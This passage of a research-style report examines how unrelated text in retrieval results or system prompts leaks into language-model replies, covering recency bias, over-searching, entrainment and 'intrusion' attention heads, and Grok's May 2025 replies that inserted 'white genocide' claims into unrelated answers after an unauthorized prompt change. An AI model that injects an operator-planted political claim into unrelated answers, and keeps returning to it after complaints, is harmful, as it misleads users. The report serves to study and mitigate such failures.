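Fang and colleagues also showed four models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, they dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. LLaMA3-8B switched to the newer-dated passage in 25% of cases on average, LLaMA3-70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%.

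Both experiments probably overstate the effect. The top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer, even if the dates had no influence on the model. In the pairwise test, any change in the model's choice counted as a move towards the newer passage, so an inconsistent model would appear to prefer new dates. The smaller effect in larger models may partly reflect steadier rankings. Repeating the test with the dates assigned the other way round would separate a preference for new dates from inconsistency.

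The seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and later tests had more mixed results. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on 7,316 queries about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. Each query came with one passage that gave the current answer and 50 that did not. Some of the 50 were outdated, and others were current but did not contain the answer. All the passages had dates.

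The rerankers often put outdated passages first. An and colleagues scored them by mean average precision, which in this test is 100 if the right passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. On queries that explicitly asked for the latest fact, scores ranged from 24 to 66. Of the wrong passages ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated, depending on the reranker and the wording of the query. An and colleagues conclude that rerankers favour older passages with richer content. But the percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they would be high by chance if most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated.

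The two studies are compatible. A newer date can help a passage when its competitors are about equally good, but a passage that matches the query in more detail can win despite an older date. Neither study tested an unrelated news story; even the wrong passages had some connection with the query. A story about a shooting competing with articles on Oracle would have only its date in its favour, so on this evidence a competent reranker should usually rank it below them.

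Dates also influence newer models when they answer questions. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave models a mixture of current and outdated pages, then swapped the dates without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. The questions were about facts that change, so a page's date was real evidence and relying on it was not simply a bias. But the test shows that a false date can mislead a model from 2026, and websites can refresh a page's date without changing anything else.

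### Searches with nothing to find

Over-searching means calling a search tool when the search cannot improve the answer, because the model already knows it or the question has no answer. Each unnecessary search is another chance for unrelated news to enter the context. If 1% of searches returned unrelated news, ten searches would have a 9.6% chance of returning some.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, about half of which could not be answered. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out something essential, such as which Georgia the user meant. The correct response to these questions was to abstain, for instance by saying that nobody knows or asking for clarification.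 In the main test, the models could search a copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of answerable questions, up from 55.5% without it. They correctly abstained on 47.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. Xie and colleagues describe these changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points in relative terms, as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%.

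Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correctly abstaining on the unanswerable questions fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The results listed for the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The benefit of search was much more consistent, since all nine models answered more questions correctly with it.

Several of the other results suggest when unnecessary searches are most likely:

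- **Poor sources:** when the models searched a noisy collection of web pages, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high as with up-to-date Wikipedia, mainly because they kept searching.
- **More searches:** as Xie and colleagues raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19 searches, correct answers levelled off after about seven, while correct abstentions kept falling.
- **Earlier questions:** in conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini became worse at abstaining if the earlier questions had all been answerable.

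One reason for the extra searching may be that documents rarely state that a question has no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions gave any sign of this. The six models in that comparison correctly declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when none did.

The main test used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so it could not measure how often an unnecessary search brings back the day's news. Something similar did happen when Grok 4 searched for its own surname and, by xAI's account, found the "MechaHitler" meme.

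The question has a false premise, like the one about tigers' eggs. The right answer was that Grok has no surname, and no page could have given a better one. But a search for Grok's name would have matched the many posts about the meme, which were on the same subject and outnumbered everything else written about it at the time. Recency weighting might have ranked them even higher, but their number alone could have been enough. This account comes from xAI, which had access to the logs, and nobody outside the company could check the individual searches.

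Instructions can reduce the problem. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was an acceptable response, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and correct answers fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstentions to 63.4%, but the models still failed on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### The case for recency

An assistant that ignored dates would avoid some unrelated news, but it would be much worse at answering questions about current events. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much assistants depend on live search in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. In their February 2026 audit, which used questions from same-day BBC reporting, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

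Suzgun and colleagues then switched search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4 had the largest drop, going from less than one error in each day's 25 questions to about 12. The models still got 51–61% right, helped by background knowledge and by having only five answers to choose from.

These scores are higher than users should expect in conversation. On a separate day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the models had to write their own answers. The comparison with and without search is still informative because both used the same format.

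The study also classified 1,497 errors. In 39% of them, the search failed to find enough relevant material. In another 33%, it found a source on the same topic with different details. For example, a model answering a Hindi question about Indian merchant sailors might use an English page with a different figure. The typical wrong source was therefore close to the subject rather than just the biggest story of the day. But the questions were detailed and about the news, so they were easier to match to sources than casual questions about other topics.

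Assistants can also fail by missing recent news. ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Maduro, apparently without searching. For somebody following a war or an evacuation, outdated information could do far more harm than a stray paragraph about another event.

Live search isn't always up to date either. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), researchers asked assistants about a web page, changed the page and asked again. OpenAI's system began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could keep giving outdated ones for a day or more. For about 90 frequently updated public homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers relied on copies stored over an hour earlier, and 7% on copies stored over a week earlier. An assistant that relies on a stored copy of a news site's homepage could present yesterday's main story as today's.

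The benefit of recency depends on the question, as it did in 2003. An and colleagues tested a method called TempRALM, which adds a document's age to its score. It raised mean average precision from 62 to 78 on questions about facts that change, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on questions with stable answers. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) also reports that, in a search for papers that fit a given passage in a review article, adding a preference for newer papers generally made the results worse at every weight the researchers tried.

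This trade-off is avoidable. An and colleagues also searched for better prompts for a language-model reranker. One prompt scored 78 on changing facts and 61 on stable ones, achieving almost the whole benefit of TempRALM with no loss on stable facts. A model that reads the query can favour recent documents only when the query calls for them, which a fixed formula cannot do. However, the benchmark questions fall clearly into one group or the other, and many real questions don't.

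### Minimum relevance and empty results

One safeguard is a relevance threshold, a minimum score that a document must reach before the system passes it to the model. In the Oracle example, a threshold of 0.50 would exclude the shooting story at any half-life. The threshold has to apply to relevance alone. With a threshold of 0.25 on the combined score and a 30-day half-life, the system would keep the shooting story at 0.30 and discard the page on Oracle at 0.20.

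Choosing the threshold is difficult because a relevance score has no fixed meaning. A score of 0.50 might indicate a good match for a short, vague query and a poor one for a long, precise query. Scores may not carry over between collections either. *vstash* found that rerankers trained on web searches made results slightly worse on technical and scientific texts. An operator would have to set the threshold using examples from its own traffic and recheck it after every change to the retriever.

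A strict threshold also removes some useful material. A news report on the Bondi Beach attack has little in common with a query about picnic spots there, so a retriever that compares meanings might give it a low score even when the user needs to know about the attack. Lowering the threshold to include the report would also let in more stories that don't matter to the user.

The alternative is to have a language model read each document and decide whether to keep it. Hu and colleagues tried this with three models on 144 questions about changing facts. In one condition, the right pages came with outdated pages and with newer ones that missed the question's specific requirements. In another, the researchers added false pages and old pages with new dates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

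| Model | Ordinary pages, unfiltered | Ordinary pages, filtered | With misleading pages added, unfiltered | With misleading pages added, filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.6 | 52.8 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.8 | 58.3 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51.4 | 55.9 | 34.8 | 19.8 |

When there were misleading pages to remove, filtering helped two models a great deal and badly hurt the third. With ordinary pages the differences were small, about four to six questions out of 144, and went in both directions. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on the model that does it. The test was harder than keeping a shooting out of an answer about Oracle, because all the distracting pages were close to the subject. The same models might do much better with plainly unrelated news.

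If nothing passes the threshold, the system can return no results. That would have been ideal for the question about Grok's surname, provided the model then answered that it had none. For a question about this morning's news, an empty result would leave the model with only its training data, and it might answer that the event hadn't happened. The software can reduce this risk by telling the model that the search found nothing suitable, so that it doesn't treat the lack of results as evidence that nothing happened.

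The model may also search again with a broader query after an empty result. Xie and colleagues' results with the noisy collection suggest that models tend to keep searching when they find nothing useful. A broader query is more likely to match the day's main story, so a threshold works best with a limit on repeated searches.

### What a high rank leaves unexplained

Ranking can explain how a story about a shooting got into the context, but not why the model wrote about it. Assistants often receive pages they don't use. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers were outdated even after its system had fetched the new version of the page.

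A page's influence also depends on how many other pages are retrieved with it. Liu and colleagues measured this by removing one page at a time and checking how much less probable the model's answer became. Under controlled conditions, doubling the number of pages reduced the influence of each by about 38%. One unrelated news story among 20 results should therefore usually affect the answer less than one among three. A dozen stories about the same event might together have a large influence, which is another reason to remove duplicates.

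A high rank also doesn't explain why an answer would leave out the subject of the question, as Grok's reply about Oracle apparently did. If Grok had received a story about the shooting followed by several articles on Oracle, it would still have had the material to answer properly.

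## How unrelated text in the context changes an answer

A news story in the context does no harm unless it affects the reply. It often does, because earlier text usually helps predict what comes next, so training gives language models a strong tendency to use whatever is in the context. Context contamination occurs when text affects a reply without giving any reason to change it. The effect can range from making the right answer slightly less probable, to changing a single word, to adding a paragraph about a shooting to a reply about Oracle. Researchers have studied the smaller effects closely, mostly in small models, but they know much less about how whole unrelated paragraphs get into replies.

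### Five kinds of context

Whether a text is irrelevant depends on the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) divide context into five classes by its relation to the question. In their running example, they put a short text before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how much the logit of the correct continuation, "Berlin", changed. The last column of the table adds an invented equivalent for the question about Oracle's finances.

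| Class | Text placed first | Change in Berlin's logit | Equivalent for the Oracle question |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Golden | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | A report on Oracle's debts |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | A false report that Oracle has no debts |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | A report on another company's debts |
| Irrelevant | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | A report on the Bondi Beach shooting |
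| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 | A stray word from a web page's menu |

A change of *x* in a token's logit multiplies its odds against any token with an unchanged logit by e^*x*. The golden sentence therefore multiplied Berlin's odds by about 120. The irrelevant sentence about computers cut them to a tenth, lowering them almost as much as the false claim about Munich did. The sentence about Paris raised them, probably because it showed what kind of answer should follow.

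The effect in this example is larger than average. Across a broader set of factual questions, a short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models tested. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the logit by 0.5.

### Words from the context become more probable

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to primary-school arithmetic problems, and models that could solve the original problems began to fail. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) describes semantic leakage, in which irrelevant information from the prompt influences what a model writes in unexpected ways. For example, if the prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, the model may make him a school bus driver. The paper reports significant leakage in 13 prominent models, and in other languages as well as English.

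Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, isolated a simpler effect. They call it contextual entrainment: a model gives a higher probability to words that have already appeared in its context, relevant or not. One of their questions was "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and the right answer was "orange". They put one of four contexts before it:

- **Related:** "On the inside, bananas are white."
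- **Irrelevant:** "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- **Random:** "Promotion"
- **Counterfactual:** "On the inside, bananas are green."

They then checked whether "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green" was more probable as the next word than when the model was given only the question. They did this for many types of fact, with up to 100,000 combinations of context and question for each type, in five models with up to 13 billion parameters (numerical weights).

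In every model and condition, a word became more probable when it appeared in the context. These words normally had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could raise them by a factor of 10 to 100. This happened even when the context was a single random word, so the cause can't be that the context seemed to contain an answer. Meaning still mattered, since false statements raised the probability more than true ones.

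Unrelated text can make a distracting word much more likely relative to the right answer without changing the answer. In the test on capital cities, the right answer still came first with the context added, but its logit's average lead over the distracting word's fell from 10.8 to 7.7. The odds in its favor fell from about 47,000 to 1 to about 2,200 to 1.

Niu and colleagues also searched Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads responsible. They gave each of its 1,024 heads an on/off switch, then looked for a small set that, when switched off, would most favour the right answer over the distracting word. They found 30 to 110 of these entrainment heads, roughly 3–10% of the total, depending on the type of fact.

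There were 36 such heads for capital cities. Turning them off dropped the distracting word from about 38th to about 1,290th among the candidates for the next word, much closer to its rank of about 1,757th with no context.

Entrainment differs from induction, in which an attention head continues a repeated pattern. If "Bondi Beach" has appeared and the text reaches "Bondi" again, an induction head makes "Beach" more likely. Entrainment does not need a repeated word like "Bondi" as a cue, so in principle a word from a news story can become more likely in a reply on any subject.

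### Whole sentences and larger models

Single-word tests can't show how whole sentences in an off-topic passage affect an answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families. They measured how likely each model was to give a sentence from the context as its answer, with and without that context.

In one test, the context was an opinion on one survey topic, such as immigrants as neighbours, and the question was about another, such as the importance of family. The opinion from the context became much more probable as an answer. On average, each token of that opinion became about 50 times as probable in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and about 29 times as probable in the 32-billion-parameter model.

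Larger models were therefore less likely to repeat the sentence. But the same context made other opinion statements that weren't in it more likely, and this effect grew with model size. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models draw more on the topic and style of the context and less on its exact words. If so, a larger model might be less likely to copy a headline but more likely to write something similar in topic or style.

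The effect of model size also depends on the kind of context. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a word's logit rose when the word had appeared in the context, using two older model families with up to 13 billion parameters. The rise followed a power law, *aN^b*, where *N* is the number of parameters. For counterfactual and related context, *b* was negative, so the rise was smaller in larger models.

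For irrelevant context, *b* was +0.09, so the rise is about 1.5 times as large in a model with 13 billion parameters as in one with 111 million. News of a shooting is irrelevant context in a question about Oracle, so larger models may not be better at ignoring it. But extending the curve to today's much larger models would be a guess.

Further training helps more clearly. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model, like an assistant, has also been trained to respond to requests. Liu and Chu tested both versions of three models on factual questions, with a true statement about a different subject in the context. Accuracy fell by an average of 32 percentage points for the base models and 4 for the instruction-tuned models. Results from base models may therefore greatly overstate the problem in assistants.

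### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

Entrainment explains why "computers" becomes more probable after a sentence about computers. That increase alone would make "Berlin" somewhat less probable, because probabilities add up to one. But the logit for "Berlin" also fell, which the increase doesn't by itself explain, because logits don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five base models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The irrelevant text was either a sentence of about 12 tokens or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100. They discarded paragraphs that mentioned the subject or the answer. They then followed the information through the network:

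1. **Adding associations.** Besides its attention heads, each layer of a model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time and adds related information to it. At "Germany", the MLPs add information about the country. The irrelevant text left this information practically unchanged, so the model had not lost what it needed to answer. But the MLPs also add associations to words like "Computers".
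2. **Carrying words forward.** A model predicts the next token from its internal state at the last token of the prompt. Some heads copy earlier words into this state, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting. When the researchers swapped the word at one position but kept the attention weights the same, the heads' output shifted towards the new word. A head that spreads its attention over several words can copy a mixture of them.
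3. **Looking for the right kind of answer.** Other heads, in the middle layers, favour words that could answer the question, such as cities when the question asks for a capital. They gave 19–27% of their attention to the right answer when the context contained it, but only about 1% to unrelated filler.

So the model does read selectively in the middle layers, but this doesn't prevent the interference, because other heads have already copied material about computers into the state at the last token. Ignoring the sentence later doesn't remove that material.

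Two experiments support this account. Kukreja and colleagues first blocked all the middle-layer heads from reading the irrelevant text at the last token, which raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. They then let the heads read the text but replaced their output with what they had produced when the text was absent. This restored 41–90% of the lost logit in four of the models, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. The heads' output must therefore have changed for reasons other than reading the irrelevant text directly. Replacing the output is a poor remedy because it also removed 45–87% of the benefit of golden context in the same four models.

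To find more specific targets, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head *h* an intrusion score:

s(h) = average of a × max(0, d₀ − d₁)

Here *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and *d₀* and *d₁* are the head's direct contributions to the right answer's logit without and with that text. If a head gives 20% of its attention to the sentence about computers, and its contribution to Berlin's logit falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its score on that question is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06. The score is zero if the head gives the sentence no attention or its contribution doesn't fall.

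The paper calls the heads with the highest scores "intrusion heads." The name can be misleading because these heads make the right answer less likely but don't necessarily add off-topic material to the reply.

Each head's output is a sum over the tokens it reads, so the researchers could separate the irrelevant text's contribution from the rest. That contribution raised the scores of words like "computers" but had almost no direct effect on Berlin's score. Berlin's score fell because the rest of the output, including the question's contribution, raised it less than it did without the irrelevant text.

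Unrelated text may change an answer partly because a head's attention weights add up to one, so attention to that text leaves less for something else. But in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, almost all of that attention came from a marker at the start of the text, not from the question, so less attention to the question can't be the whole explanation. Neutral filler text also caused much of the same damage, which suggests that some of it comes simply from adding text.

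In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads was among Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads, so the two groups are not the same heads under different names. This doesn't prove that the groups are unrelated, because two random sets of these sizes would have no heads in common about half the time.

### Blocking heads as a remedy

If a few attention heads cause much of the problem, switching them off might help. A practical fix would have to work for news on any topic, though, and Niu and colleagues found different entrainment heads for different types of fact.

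Later work found considerable overlap. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for heads in Llama-3.1-8B using 19 types of fact, from capital cities to the tools for a task. A search over all the types together selected 80 heads, and 75 of these also appeared in at least one search limited to a single type. On average, switching off the 80 heads more than reversed the harm from a distracting fact. But Zheng and Shi counted only cases where the fact had clearly done harm, and all the answers were single tokens.

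Liu and Chu found a smaller shared set of heads, 2–4% of those in each of six models. Switching off this set roughly halved sentence-level entrainment. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points when there was distracting context and fell by 2.3 points when there was none. An assistant that always used this method would be more accurate overall only if distracting context was common.

Kukreja and colleagues kept the intrusion heads active but blocked them from reading the context at the last token. They blocked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and excluded heads that the model also needs for finding answers in useful text. They chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, and then blocked the same heads in four harder tests that included irrelevant material. Two tests used arithmetic problems, one used questions about biomedical abstracts, and one, HotpotQA,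 used questions that require two Wikipedia passages.

On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy that the models had lost to the irrelevant material. This figure may be slightly high, because recovery on the biomedical test is 63% in the main results but 45% in an appendix, where the methods are compared under matching conditions. With the lower figure, the average would be about 52%.

The researchers also tried an oracle, a method that uses information a real system would not have. They ran the model a second time without the irrelevant text and copied its entire internal state at the last token, in one late layer, into the original run. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA when eight irrelevant paragraphs accompanied the two useful ones:

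| Model | No irrelevant text | Eight irrelevant paragraphs | About ten heads masked | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 18 | 47 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 24 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 22 | 52 | 52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 18 | 38 | 42 |

The oracle shows that nearly all the damage passes through the state at the last token, but it is useless as a remedy because it requires running the model without the irrelevant text. An operator who already knows which text is irrelevant could delete it instead.

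The mask doesn't require a second run, but it has other drawbacks. The operator needs access to the model's internals and has to find the heads again for each new model. The software must also specify which part of the prompt to mask, since the mask doesn't distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. When a useful sentence and an irrelevant one appeared together, as they usually do in search results, masking 20 intrusion heads across both made the right answer less probable in three of the five models.

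The mask can also lower accuracy when the extra text was helping. In one biomedical test, adding an unrelated abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, masking ten heads barely changed the correct answer's logit on simple factual questions, so the gains seen in base models may not carry over to assistants.

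### From a likelier word to an off-topic paragraph

The experiments on entrainment and intrusion heads mostly measured the next word or a short answer. A reply has hundreds of positions at which it could go off topic, so a small chance at each could add up. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens, and each position has an independent 0.01% chance of starting an off-topic passage. The chance of at least one such passage is

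1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300 ≈ 3%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.01%, an invented figure. Using 0.001% would give a result of 0.3%, and using 0.1% would give 26%. News in the context can make single words ten times as likely. If it did the same for off-topic starts, a rare fault could become common. No experiment has yet measured that chance for whole passages.

The estimate assumes that positions are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance of at least one off-topic passage can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 300 × 0.01% = 3%. If off-topic passages tend to occur in the same replies, fewer replies will contain one. For example, if they always came in threes, 1% of replies would be affected.

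A change of subject is much more likely at some positions in a reply than at others. After "Oracle's debt rose to", the reply is very unlikely to continue with Bondi Beach, while the start of a paragraph leaves more room for a new subject. Each new word also joins the context, so two paragraphs about Oracle make further words about Oracle more probable, just as one sentence about the shooting makes a second more probable. The first sentence may therefore matter more than all the later positions together. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before picking one, which would rule out some off-topic starts.

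A word becoming more likely is also different from the answer changing subject. "Shooting" might appear in a remark about share prices shooting up, and a paragraph about the attack might begin with "On Sunday". Liu and Chu's sentence measurements are closer to what happens in an intrusion, but they score each token as if the model had already written the earlier part of the sentence. They therefore measure how easily a copied sentence continues more than how often one begins.

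Entrainment could easily explain the name "Edward Crabtree" in Grok's reply about a children's book, since the model only had to repeat one name from its context. It explains the Oracle reply less well, because a small rise in the probability of words about the attack would rarely outweigh everything in the question that pointed to Oracle.

### Length, position and repetition

Kukreja and colleagues varied the length of the irrelevant text from one token to 300. The right answer's logit stopped falling at about 50 tokens, though longer texts led to more copying of their words. A headline and two sentences might therefore weaken an answer about as much as a longer article, but the article would supply more off-topic words.

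The number of separate documents seems to matter more. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68% of questions correctly with no irrelevant paragraphs and 70% with two, but 44% with four and 18% with eight. These paragraphs were more confusing than a single sentence about computers because the model had to find two useful passages among them.

Kukreja and colleagues found that a short irrelevant text on its own had similar effects whether it came before the question, in the middle or at the end. Position does matter when the context also contains the answer. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested a small model with 1.9 billion parameters. It did best when the passage with the answer came right before the question, and worst when that passage was between irrelevant ones. With the answer passage furthest from the question, accuracy fell from 45% with one irrelevant passage to 38% with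 four. A news story would therefore probably do more harm between an article on Oracle and the question than before the article.

During a major event, the same names appear in many search results. These experiments did not test such repetition, but the way attention works suggests that it should strengthen the effect. If one mention of "Bondi" would get 2% of a head's attention, twelve mentions with the same score would together get 0.24 / (0.98 + 0.24), or about 20%. Repeated phrases also give induction heads more patterns to continue.

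### Evidence from larger models

The studies of individual heads used small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internals to switch heads off. The largest models in Kukreja and colleagues' study had about 70 billion parameters, and the team tried only the oracle on them. Adding one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 58% to 41% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 90% to 84%. Larger models can therefore lose accuracy too, but these results don't show whether the same kinds of heads are responsible.

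Average accuracy can also hide part of the effect, as *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) points out. If irrelevant text changes ten answers out of 100, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) therefore uses a distraction rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong when irrelevant text is added.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) provides the best evidence on leading commercial models. The researchers gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and guessed which one went with a given word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

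The secret word never appeared in the stories, but it often influenced them. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. Guesses of the word were right 78% of the time for Opus 4.6, 79% for Llama 4 and 64% for Grok 4, but only 42% for GPT-5.4, which is significantly below chance. Holtzman and West think this suggests that the word still influenced GPT-5.4's stories, but in a way that misled the guesser.

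The effect depended on how much freedom the task gave the model. Short jokes showed no influence, partly because some models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 showed a clear influence. Stories leave many choices open, such as the setting and the main character, and a word in the context can determine them when nothing else does. On this evidence, recent news is more likely to affect a story or a list of ideas than an answer about Oracle's finances.

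This is still an indirect test of how news affects answers. The instructions drew attention to the secret word, while a news article among search results usually comes with no comment. Influence on a story's theme is also much subtler than a paragraph about an unrelated event. But the experiment shows that larger models are not automatically better at keeping material out of their writing. In the Llama 3 family, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable influence, while for the 70-billion-parameter model the guesses were right 84% of the time.

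Training models on irrelevant text may help more than making them larger. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an 80-billion-parameter model, found that adding documents that did not contain the answer lowered the model's scores by 30–40%. After the model was trained on questions accompanied by irrelevant text, the drop was 10%. The documents came from a search related to the question, so they were probably harder to ignore than a story about a shooting.

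## When material from the system prompt turns up in replies

The model receives the system prompt with every question, including those that need no search. Some operators put news in it, and most fill it with instructions, examples and product information. In this report, "system-prompt leakage" means that some of this material appears in a reply that doesn't need it, as it would if Claude's notice about export controls appeared in an answer about Oracle's finances.

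Security researchers often use the same word for extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to reveal its prompt. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) asked Claude for an exact copy of all its tool descriptions and got a list of 23 tools. The reply answered his question, so the prompt material in it was relevant.

A model may also mention something because the operator told it to. If an airline instructs its assistant to promote a loyalty scheme in every reply, the scheme will appear in answers about lost luggage. The user gets irrelevant material, as with leakage, but here the airline chose to include it.

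### Why the prompt may weigh more than a search result

One reason is that text in the system prompt is present for every question. Suppose a news item that is in the context turns up in one of every 10,000 unrelated replies, and search brings the item into the context for 1% of unrelated questions. Over a million such questions, search would cause one stray mention, while putting the item in the system prompt would cause 100. These figures are invented, but the ratio depends only on the 1%.

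The other reason is that developers train assistants to act on the system prompt, while a search result is material to consult. The evidence that this makes prompt text more intrusive is indirect. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts of two successive models. The older one specified one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one has no numbers, only an instruction to use as many calls as needed. Breunig suspects that Claude had been following the numbers too literally. He also describes a reviewer, Mike Taylor, who got much better slides from Claude Fable after deleting a good part of his instructions for making them.

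Literal obedience could make a model either more or less likely to repeat material from the system prompt, though, since one that follows every line closely should also follow a line telling it not to mention something.

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, offers a simpler explanation: system prompts are much longer than most questions. He counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for Claude's search tool alone. A ten-token question added to those would make up less than 0.2% of the text. This explanation is a practitioner's impression, not an experimental result. Length can't be enough on its own, since most of Claude's replies show no obvious trace of the thousands of tokens that precede them.

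### Grok and South Africa, 14 May 2025

On 12 May 2025, the United States welcomed 59 white South Africans as refugees, and President Trump said, without evidence, that they were escaping a genocide. Earlier that year, a South African court had called "white genocide" imagined, and police data suggest that attacks on farms affect all racial groups. Musk, who owns xAI and comes from South Africa, had promoted the claim for months.

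The next day Musk shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road. Another user had said there was one cross for every murdered white farmer. When people asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses stood for farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began bringing up South Africa in replies about almost anything. A baseball podcast asked it for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a Baltimore Orioles player. Grok gave a figure for his overall value to the team, then turned to "the South African context". It discussed the song "Kill the Boer", the courts' view that the song is protected speech, and the dispute over farm murders, as 404 Media reported.

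Another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered "twice since 2020", then abruptly began a paragraph on whether the genocide was real. In *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, Nolan and Smith (2025) reproduce that paragraph and a request to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok told the Pope's followers to drop their weapons and build a base together, then turned to South Africa. It responded similarly to questions about enterprise software and a picture of a dog.

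In most of the published examples, Grok answered the question first. One exception was its reply to "Are we fucked?", which tied the question to the genocide in the first sentence. When users complained that the subject was irrelevant, Grok apologized and then returned to it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that CNBC reproduced the responses from several accounts. But the only prompt it quotes is a question about whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss white genocide, so a reply about South Africa would have been on topic. Reporters wrote that the subject came up in nearly every thread, but none published a count.

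By Thursday morning Grok was answering normally again, and many of the replies had disappeared from X. That night xAI posted a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, somebody had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok account on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and got around the company's review process. xAI promised three measures:

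- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

### What Grok said about itself

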